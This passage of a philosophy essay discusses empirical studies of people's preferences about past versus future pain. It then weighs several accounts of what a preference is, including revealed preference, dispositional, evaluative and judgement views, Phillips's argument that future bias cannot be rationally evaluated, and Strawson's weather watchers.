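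It is unclear why so many of these people gave up their preference at once when Wheeler's participants often didn't. The review *Bias Towards the Future* offers two explanations for a similar conflict between Lee's results and the finding by Greene and others that most people would rather have ten unpleasant events behind them than one ahead. Asking people who they would rather be may lead them to compare whole lives from the outside. Lee's characters could remember their injections, so two past injections might also mean more bad memories to come.

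Memory does seem to matter. *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory* (Shardlow, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment by Lee's team. When people imagined that they would never remember the pain, most hoped to have had ten painful events in the past rather than one in the future. When they imagined that their memories would soon return, they had no clear preference. Parfit gave his patient amnesia to keep memory out of the comparison, but this also removed one of the usual reasons for minding a past pain.

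To separate pain from the memory of pain, Shardlow and colleagues placed both options in the future or both in the past. Participants imagined having a brain disease that required either one hour of painful treatment, which they would remember, or ten hours, which they would not. Only 10% to 14% preferred the ten forgotten hours when the treatment was still to come, but when it was over, 41% of those waiting to learn which treatment they had received hoped it was the ten hours.

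In a second experiment, 89 people considered only past treatment and could say that they had no preference. The single remembered hour was the choice of 47%, the ten forgotten hours of 33%, and 20% had no preference. The remembered hour was the only option that left a bad memory for the future, so someone who gave past pain no weight had no obvious reason to want it. (A few people said that they would rather not lose part of their lives, even a painful part, and a few feared lasting harm from ten hours of pain, although the story ruled it out.)

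The researchers then asked those who preferred the ten forgotten hours how long the treatment would have to last before they changed their minds. Most switched by about 25 hours, but around a quarter wouldn't switch even at 100. These people, about 8% of the whole sample, are the most likely to give past pain no weight. Philosophers who say we are completely indifferent to our past suffering seem to be describing a small minority.

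### Time, dread and evolution

Caruso, Latham and Miller, in *Is Future Bias just a Manifestation of the Temporal Value Asymmetry?*, consider two explanations besides practical irrelevance. One is that people believe time flows, with past events receding and future ones approaching. The other is that future events seem closer, more controllable and less certain than past ones, and so attract more attention and emotion. All three explanations could be true. Because the explanation based on how events seem also involves control, the experiment with the aliens can't distinguish it from practical irrelevance.

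That experiment gives some evidence against explaining future bias entirely by beliefs about time. The earlier shocks were in the past whether or not people could affect them, but people answered differently depending on whether they could. People were also less future-biased when more past shocks were at stake. Latham and colleagues count this against the explanation too, because being past doesn't come in degrees. This second point is weaker, because someone who believes that time flows might think that a pain matters less once it is past but still matters.

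Wheeler's studies suggest that people discount the past partly because of emotion. When people chose between four hours of surgery yesterday and two hours tomorrow, 61% preferred the past operation for themselves, but only 35% preferred it for a friend and 34% for a stranger. People can no more change a stranger's past than their own, so lack of control alone doesn't explain the difference. Dread might, because people feel their own dread most keenly. Those deciding for themselves were also more likely to say they wanted to avoid worry and get the operation over with.

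If people prefer pain to be in the past partly because they dread future pain, some of what looks like future bias is compatible with temporal neutrality. Someone facing a painful operation tomorrow suffers dread this evening as well as pain tomorrow, and a temporally neutral person would count both.

Lee and colleagues think the early appearance of these preferences is some evidence that people evolved to care more about the future. With a simplified story, 73% of four- and five-year-olds wanted their painful injection to be over. But most also wanted their treat of donuts to be over, and some explained that having already had the donuts would make them happy. If they had simply cared more about the future, they should have wanted the donuts to come later. From about seven, children began to talk about looking forward to things, so part of the adult pattern may depend on learning that anticipation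 is pleasant.

There is also evidence on whether people change their prices as Victoria did. Caruso and colleagues report that people in earlier experiments awarded more money for work still to be done than for the same work already finished. Lee and colleagues note that this difference disappears when the same people price both at once, which suggests that people regard the difference as a mistake. People don't seem to regard future bias about pain as a mistake. In the alien experiment, 84% of those who compared equal numbers of shocks without any control thought it better for the last one to be over.

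### Asking about yesterday

Researchers cannot check people's stated preferences about past operations against their choices, as economists can with shoppers, because nobody can choose to have had an operation yesterday. Caruso and colleagues treat survey answers as evidence of people's preferences that further evidence could overturn. Some of the answers are certainly unreliable. In Wheeler's first study, 39% of those who preferred the past operation agreed that they would prefer it however long it lasted, but only 31% preferred it at sixteen hours.

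*Why are people so darn past biased?* gives a more striking example. Participants imagined being an astronaut who wakes up unsure whether the ship has already served a meal they hate, which is served once on the voyage. In an earlier study, people had rated their agreement with a statement about when they would prefer the meal to be, and most preferred it to be in the past. The new study used the same story but had people answer with a slider between "yesterday" and "tomorrow". This time only 18% wanted the meal to be over, and 69% preferred it to be still to come. Perhaps the 69% imagined not eating it, which they could do only if the ship hadn't served it yet.

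Even so, people seem to have preferences about things they cannot change. On Friday, 85% of Wheeler's participants preferred one past operation to the other. Someone who thinks that preferences exist to guide choice can reply that an ability need not be useful every time, so people who rank pains in order to avoid them may go on ranking pains they can no longer avoid. This reply fits the finding that most people asked on Friday preferred the shorter operation, as most people had on Monday, when a choice would still have been possible. It also fits the experiment with the aliens, in which people gave the past more weight when they had a use for doing so.

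The surveys also give some evidence of how many people could be pain pumps. In Lee's experiments, those who switched at two past pains apparently count a past pain as more than half as bad as a future one, but some of them may still discount past pain enough to take Wednesday's pill if they dislike risk as Nadia does. Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment in which about a quarter of people were both risk-averse and future-biased, and these people did make a self-defeating series of choices like Nadia's.

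## What a preference is if it need not show in action

On Friday, most of Wheeler's participants said which of two past operations they preferred, although nobody could change either. Whether these answers reported preferences depends on what a preference is.

Four common accounts of preference differ on three cases. Maurice likes an evening at home better if he has turned down only a trip to Rome, which is innocent, than if he has turned down mountaineering, which is cowardly. Nadia wakes up on Wednesday hoping that she had the four-hour operation yesterday and won't have the two-hour one tomorrow. Petra hopes that Tom will sweep the stairs, which is up to him.

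| A preference is | Maurice | Nadia | Petra |
|---|---|---|---|
| a pattern in someone's choices | No preference | No preference | A preference only if some choice of hers reveals it, such as which flat she took |
| a disposition to choose, if someone offered the choice | Doubtful, because the offer would change the outcomes | A preference only if imaginary powers over the past count | A preference |
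| an overall comparative evaluation | A preference | A preference, if her hope reflects everything she cares about | A preference |
| a judgement about which is more desirable | A preference, if he has made the judgement | A preference only if she judges as she hopes | A preference, if she has made the judgement |

### Choices that people make or would make

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without mentioning states of mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not adopted so strict a definition, but revealed preference theory, which grew out of his proposal, still has defenders. In its strictest form, the theory holds that a preference is just a pattern in the choices that someone actually makes.

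Petra's case is the most awkward of the three for this version. Game theorists begin by giving each player a ranking of all the outcomes, including those that differ only in what somebody else does. If Petra had no such ranking until she chose a flat, an economist couldn't use it to predict which flat she would choose.

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends a looser version of the view that preferences are only summaries of choice. Her version also counts what people would choose in hypothetical situations. People choose out of habit, impulse or duty, and sometimes after long calculation. Researchers have also applied decision theory to rats and pigeons. If preferences only summarize choices, one theory can cover all these cases without guessing at what goes on in the chooser's mind.

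Thoma's other argument concerns how finely the theory has to describe options. Suppose someone drinks coffee one morning, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To count her choices as consistent, the theory has to distinguish coffee on a quiet morning from coffee before a meeting. But we would normally explain her choices by her liking for the taste of coffee and her wish to be calm, and neither is an attitude to such finely described options. Thoma doubts that people usually have such attitudes, and concludes that preferences in decision theory are better understood as descriptions of behaviour.

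Choices reveal little unless we know what people think they are choosing. Someone who eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado, has not shown a taste for wasabi. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) accepts that economists need to consider such beliefs when they describe people's options, but denies that they also need to consider motives. According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024), the proposal is that a description should include any feature whose perceived presence or absence would change the person's choice.

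This rule distinguishes staying at home when mountaineering is on offer from staying at home when it is not, without anyone asking Maurice about cowardice. The option of mountaineering changes what he chooses, since he stays at home when the alternative is Rome but goes to Rome when mountaineering is also on offer.

But if what else is on offer counts as a feature, the rule does the same for Herb and his car shares. Suppose a broker offers him all three shares and he buys Fiat. If Renault had not been on offer, he would have bought Volkswagen, so Renault's presence made a difference. The same is true whichever share he buys, because for each one there is another he would choose over it if only those two were on offer. The rule would therefore split the options of anyone whose choices form a loop, and transitivity would again rule out no pattern of choices.

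Beck has a different objection to the rule. The obvious reason why a feature makes a difference to someone's choices is that the person's motives respond to it. An economist deciding which features to include therefore has to gather the same information as someone who asks about motives directly. In Maurice's case, the account also fails to give him a ranking of the two homes once we have distinguished them, because he never chooses between them.

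A defender can reply that "preference" is a technical term in economics. As Beck notes, an economist who accepts the theory can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine, and mean that she is in a certain state of mind. She can also agree that Nadia has a hope while denying that it is a preference in the economist's sense. This definition is reasonable for studying what people buy, but it leaves open whether Nadia's hope limits what else she can rationally want.

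### When the offer changes the outcome

On another account, preferring one thing to another means being disposed to choose it if offered both. This account fits Omar, who never gets to choose between the arcade and the café but could if they opened on the same day. It also fits Petra, if we imagine her as Tom's employer, who could send him out to sweep.

Offering someone a choice can change what they are comparing. If someone offers Maurice a choice between mountaineering and staying home without having turned down mountaineering, the offer itself makes staying home cowardly. So if he then goes mountaineering, we learn nothing new about him.

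Petra may want Tom to sweep because he feels like helping. If so, she can't get what she wants by sending him out, because he would then be sweeping for another reason. Nadia's preference might change if she could affect what happened on Tuesday. In the experiment with the aliens, people who could affect past pain gave it more weight than people who couldn't.

Dreier answered by holding the description of the outcome fixed and imagining the choice anyway. But if the choice is impossible, it is hard to say what "would choose" means. On the best-known theories of such conditionals, those of Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, any statement about what would happen if something impossible were the case is trivially true. Maurice would then choose the innocent home over mountaineering and also mountaineering over the innocent home. If we instead treat all such statements as false, he has no preference.

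Some philosophers think that statements of this kind can be true or false in more interesting ways. Even if they are right, something about Maurice has to make it true that he would choose the innocent home. The natural candidate is that he already ranks it higher. But then the ranking explains the imagined choice, so it can't consist in that choice.

A related problem arises for dispositions. C. B. Martin imagined a dead wire attached to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor touches it. Current would flow if you touched the wire with a conductor, but this doesn't show that the wire is live now. A common response is to look at the wire's condition before the test. We could similarly identify Nadia's preference with the state she is in before anyone offers her power over the past, even if the offer would change that state. This reply doesn't help with Maurice, because the offer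 changes the evening at home and may leave his ranking exactly as it was.

Another option is to test for a preference by a response other than action. Suppose Maurice has forgotten what he did one weekend long ago and finds his diary. It will show either that he stayed at home after turning down Rome or that he went mountaineering. He can prefer to read one rather than the other, even though nobody has offered him a choice. Nadia's relief at good news from the nurse would also count, as would Petra's pleasure on hearing a broom on the stairs.

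But relief and pleasure are not choices, and they may not be preferences either. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, separates liking one thing more than another from choosing it and from judging it better. Likings respond to part of what matters and can conflict. You can enjoy someone's company because he is witty and dislike it because he is callous. Maurice might find the entry restful and be glad to read that he had stayed at home, although he would rather have gone mountaineering all things considered. His response after considering everything would be an evaluation.

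### Dispositions, menus and gambles

Wedgwood has a more general reason for denying that preferences are mere dispositions. Suppose you are disposed, when you look at the sky, to be 70% confident that it will rain and, when you look at the forecast, to be 40% confident that it won't. Holding both degrees of confidence at once would be irrational, because they add up to more than 100%. But Wedgwood thinks it is not clearly irrational to have both dispositions, as long as you never manifest both at the same time.

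If the same is true of preferences, it is no longer clear that transitivity applies to Omar. On Saturdays he acts on his disposition to choose the arcade over the bookshop, and on Sundays he acts on his disposition to choose the bookshop over the café. He never acts on his disposition to choose between the arcade and the café. A loop among these three dispositions might then be no worse than the two dispositions about rain.

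Gustafsson's version of the dispositional account avoids this problem because it takes preferences to be dispositions to rank things rather than to choose them. Omar can rank all three places while he waits for a bus, and if his rankings form a loop, he has all of them in mind at once. On this version, Maurice can also have a preference between outcomes that nobody could offer him, but the account loses the connection with choice that it was meant to provide.

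On either version, people may not know their own preferences. *Uncertain preferences in rational decision* (2020) points out that if preferences depend on what you would choose, you can be unsure of them because you are unsure how you would choose. If the opening hours changed, Omar could find out how he would choose, but Maurice can only imagine his choice.

Wedgwood also considers treating a preference as an actual but conditional choice. To prefer A to B would be to settle now on A rather than B, if one takes either. To allow for ties, he says that people first decide which options are eligible, and then pick one of these arbitrarily. But whether an option is eligible can depend on which others are available. Suppose someone can't rank a career in the army against one in the church, so both are eligible. If we add an army career with $500 more in salary, the original army career is no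 longer eligible, but the church still is. On this account, she would prefer the church to the original army career only when the better-paid one was available.

One could split each career according to what else was on offer, as Maurice splits home. Wedgwood objects that this would undermine the theorems that economists use to derive utilities from choices. These theorems require that any outcome can be a prize in any gamble. But staying home without having turned down a mountaineering trip can't be a prize in a gamble that Maurice chooses over the trip, since choosing the gamble means turning down the trip.

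Some gambles could still tell us a good deal, however. Take Maurice's cousin Odile, who prefers both home and mountaineering to Rome, which leaves open how she ranks the innocent home against mountaineering. Suppose that she likes all three better than a visit to the dentist, and that on separate occasions she is indifferent between:

- Rome for certain, and an even chance of an evening at home or the dentist
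- Rome for certain, and an 80% chance of mountaineering with a 20% chance of the dentist

If the dentist has a utility of 0 and Rome a utility of 1, the innocent home has a utility of 2 (1 divided by 0.5) and mountaineering 1.25 (1 divided by 0.8). On the first occasion mountaineering isn't available, so the evening at home remains innocent. Nobody has offered her a choice between the innocent home and mountaineering, but if she maximises expected utility, she can't consistently say that she prefers mountaineering.

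This extends the reach of Constraint, the claim that every preference limits which others one can rationally hold. If Odile reversed her imagined preference, she could keep the same choices between sure outcomes, but she would have to change how she gambles. The calculation assumes that a single scale covers outcomes that could never appear in the same gamble. Wedgwood objects that the usual theorems can't establish this assumption, so a defender would have to argue for it in some other way.

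### Evaluations and judgements

The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preferences "total subjective comparative evaluations". According to Wedgwood, Hausman means that someone who prefers one thing to another ranks it higher after considering everything she takes to matter. People don't need an offer to rank things this way, so Maurice, Nadia and Petra can all do so.

It is harder to say what an evaluation is. Hausman describes it mainly by its role: it satisfies the usual axioms and combines with beliefs to determine choices. Wedgwood replies that a judgement about which option is better would do the same, and he treats the evaluation account and the judgement account as one. Hausman's description also fits Nadia badly, because on Wednesday no belief could combine with her ranking of the two operations to produce a choice between them.

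Hausman could answer that the agent's ranking is of a kind that normally guides choice. Beck's defence of functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, supports this answer. Beck suggests that the coffee drinker's preference could be the whole mechanism that leads her to coffee on quiet mornings and tea before meetings. She still has the whole mechanism on quiet mornings, when the part that responds to meetings is inactive. She also doesn't need a conscious attitude to every finely described option, which answers much of Thoma's worry.

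Nadia might likewise have a mechanism for ranking pains that would guide her if she had a choice and still produces hopes when she doesn't. This is plausible for people who prefer the shorter operation on both Monday and Friday. It is less clear for Wednesday, when many people's rankings reverse. If dread of the coming operation causes the reversal, Nadia's hope may come from something that plays only a small part in her considered choices.

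Richard Bradley, in contrast, takes preferences to be judgements, all things considered, about which of two prospects is more desirable. Nadia may long to hear that the four-hour operation is over while judging that two hours of pain would be better. Bradley's account then implies that she prefers the two-hour operation. Some people do seem to be divided in this way. In the experiment with the aliens, when 100 past shocks were at stake, more people said that they would refuse the future shock than thought refusing was better.

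Many people would find it strange to describe someone praying for the nurse to say "four hours" as judging which outcome is better, all things considered. But treating preferences as such judgements has an advantage for anyone who wants preferences to be transitive. People tend to revise these judgements when they find a contradiction, whereas they often keep their hopes despite one.

A more serious problem is that, on this account, someone who has made no judgement has no preference. Thoma objects that people often choose sensibly and for reasons without making any such judgement. Odile, too, may never have compared the innocent home with mountaineering, although her other attitudes determine how the two compare. One can repair the account by saying that people prefer whatever their own reasons support, whether or not they have worked it out. Odile would then have the preference, but could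 be mistaken about it.

Wedgwood raises a difficulty about uncertainty. Suppose someone is 55% confident that A is better than B by one unit, and 45% confident that B is better than A by ten units. She thinks A is more likely to be better, but she should choose B, because its expected advantage is 0.45 × 10 − 0.55 × 1, or 3.95 units. To keep preference in line with rational choice, we would have to say that she prefers whichever option has the higher expected goodness.

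If that is what preferences are, and her degrees of confidence are coherent, her preferences must be transitive, including those about yesterday and about what Tom does, because expected goodness is a number. But Wedgwood points out that a theory of rational choice then doesn't need preferences, because estimates of goodness are enough to explain which choices are rational. This is also unwelcome to Humeans, who wanted to explain rational choice by what people want, without appealing to what is good.

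### Whether Nadia's hope can be rational or irrational

Phillips (2021), in *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable*, argues that future bias is neither rational nor irrational, whereas all the arguments so far have assumed that it is one or the other. The argument depends on a distinction between two senses of "preference". In the behavioural sense, you can have a preference just by choosing something or sincerely saying that you prefer it. By circling an answer on a questionnaire, you could prefer sitting on a round square to standing on a round triangle. In the non-behavioural sense, a preference is a conscious state that represents the things you are comparing and fits together with your beliefs and desires.

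Future bias has to involve preferences in the non-behavioural sense, Phillips argues, because its definition mentions the person's reason. Nadia is future-biased only if she prefers the longer operation because it is past. Applied to her, the argument runs as follows:

1. If Nadia could not adequately represent one of the operations for the purpose of comparing them, her preference between them can't be rational or irrational.
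2. If she represents the four-hour operation as present, she is not representing it as past.
3. To represent it adequately, she must represent it as past, because its being past is her reason for preferring it.
4. To represent it adequately, she must also represent it as present. She has to take account of how much it hurt, which means imagining the pain from the inside, as something happening now.
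5. So she can't represent it adequately, and her preference is neither rational nor irrational.

Phillips's first premise requires only that people be able to picture their options when they compare them, not that they always do so. If your boss asks whether you would rather watch a film or scrub the floor, and you answer by imagining a trip to the zoo and a nap, you haven't compared the two options you were asked about. But you could have, so your preference for the film can still be rational.

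Phillips defends the fourth premise with a story about a magician who offers you either a wonderful holiday in your past or a merely pleasant one in your future. You could compare the two lives from the outside, as sequences of events, but then neither holiday would be past or future. You could consider them from your actual present, but your past doesn't include the wonderful holiday. Or you could imagine being in a present where you have already had the wonderful holiday.

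The last option is the most promising, but it is easy to imagine the wrong thing. You may imagine only having a pleasant memory, whereas the magician offered a holiday, which you could have had and forgotten. Phillips thinks that to include the holiday itself, you must imagine having it, and that you then no longer imagine it as past.

The fourth premise seems to confuse how Nadia imagines the pain with when she thinks it happened. She can imagine what hours of surgery feel like and also believe that those hours were yesterday. Phillips considers a similar reply, and objects that someone who switches between two representations loses the sense that the experience is past. But Nadia can keep both representations in mind and believe that they concern the same operation. Similarly, someone buying a piano can imagine how it will sound, measure the doorway, and use both in deciding without combining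 them into one picture.

Parallel reasoning would also prove too much. Suppose Nadia would rather a stranger suffer for four hours than suffer for two herself, because the stranger's pain isn't hers. To judge how bad the stranger's pain would be, she imagines it from the inside, as if it were her own. But she must also represent it as the stranger's. If she can't do both, her selfishness is neither rational nor irrational. Phillips allows that preferences about other people may require imagining their experiences from the inside, so it is hard to see how to accept one argument and reject the other.

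The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with transitivity. Suppose that on Wednesday Nadia prefers four hours of past pain to two hours of future pain, two hours of future pain to three hours of past pain, and three hours of past pain to four. These preferences form a cycle, so she ought to change at least one of them. Yet the first is future-biased, so on Phillips's view it can't be rationally criticized. Phillips could say that the set is irrational although one of its members can't be. But then future bias is subject to rational requirements, in the way that moderate Humeans think every preference is.

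Phillips acknowledges that rejecting the requirement about representation may be the best response, but offers a puzzle of Parfit's as a reason to keep it. Most people think it irrational to prefer a smaller pleasure merely because it is nearer, but rational to prefer a future pleasure merely because it is future, and it is hard to justify treating the two biases differently. The puzzle disappears if future bias is neither rational nor irrational. We can still criticise people who favour the near future, because we can define that bias by what they do, such as taking one marshmallow now instead of two in fifteen minutes. We can't define future bias in this way, because nobody can act to bring about a past pleasure.

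This would be a real gain, but it makes the difference between the two biases depend on people being able to act on only one of them. Someone who already thinks rationality applies only to what can guide action will welcome that. Others will think Nadia's loop shows why it can't be right.

### The weather watchers

Nadia, Maurice and Petra all act on plenty of other preferences. But in *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson imagines creatures that never act at all, the weather watchers. They are intelligent, rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts and emotions, and they want the weather to turn out in particular ways. But they lack the physical equipment for any kind of behaviour, and are not even disposed to behave. Strawson thinks such creatures are possible, and concludes that wanting something doesn't require any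 disposition to act.

Suppose one watcher prefers snow to rain, and its neighbour prefers rain to snow. Neither will ever move, so no pattern of choice distinguishes them. But the first is delighted when snow falls and disappointed when it turns to rain, while the second feels the reverse. The first may also look forward to winter and dwell on past blizzards. These differences seem enough for them to have opposite preferences. If we take away the feelings and thoughts as well, it is hard to say what the difference could be.

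Defenders of the dispositional account might ask what the first watcher would do if it had an arm and two levers, one that brought snow and one that brought rain. But we would have to build the arm, and we could connect it so that a longing for snow made it pull either lever. The connection would count as correct if the arm pulled the lever for the weather the watcher wanted. So we would need to know what the watcher wanted before we could use the arm as a test.

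A more ambitious objection comes from Donald Davidson and David Lewis. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, examine their idea that someone who knew all the physical facts about a person could work out what she believes and desires. The interpreter would infer her preferences from her behaviour, then use decision theory to derive her degrees of belief and desire. With a weather watcher, the interpreter would have no behaviour to start from.

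Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that the method fails even for Karla. They say that if it relies on existing decision theories, it leaves several interpretations open, doesn't apply to ordinary people, or uses information that the interpreter couldn't have. If they are right, we can't dismiss the watchers merely because this method would find no preferences in them. Their argument doesn't show that the watchers are possible, and someone could still tie desires to behaviour in another way.

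G. E. M. Anscombe ties wanting to action in *Intention* (1957), where she writes that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". A dog that wants a piece of meat goes after it. She distinguishes this kind of wanting from wishing, hoping and the feeling of desire, and holds that it can't exist in someone who does nothing towards getting the thing. On this view the watchers don't want snow, but they may still hope for it.

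Anscombe's claim doesn't by itself show that the watchers have no preferences, because someone can rank outcomes by what she hopes for as well as by what she wants. But it does raise doubt about whether hoping could exist without any wanting. Nadia's hope on Wednesday is easy to understand because she tries to avoid pain whenever she can, and on Monday she would have tried to avoid the longer operation. A person who becomes completely paralysed has also often tried to get what she wanted in the past, and would try again if she recovered.

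The watchers have never tried to get anything, so nothing of this kind connects their feelings to wanting. A critic could say that the first watcher enjoys the snow when it falls, as someone might enjoy an unexpected smell of bread, but didn't prefer it beforehand. Strawson's best answer is that the watcher thinks about snow before it comes, compares it with rain, and is disappointed if it rains. This is a good reason to credit the watcher with a preference, but only if we can recognise disappointment in a creature that has never tried to get anything.

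If the watchers do have preferences, money pumps can't show that these must be transitive. Suppose a third watcher prefers snow to rain, rain to wind and wind to snow. It can't choose, so nobody could exploit it through a series of trades. Gustafsson appeals to merely possible trades, but a creature incapable of choosing could never make those either. One could answer that an ordinary agent with the same preferences could be money-pumped. Without that answer, the argument against cyclic preferences has to rest on what it means to prefer one thing to another, as Davidson thought.
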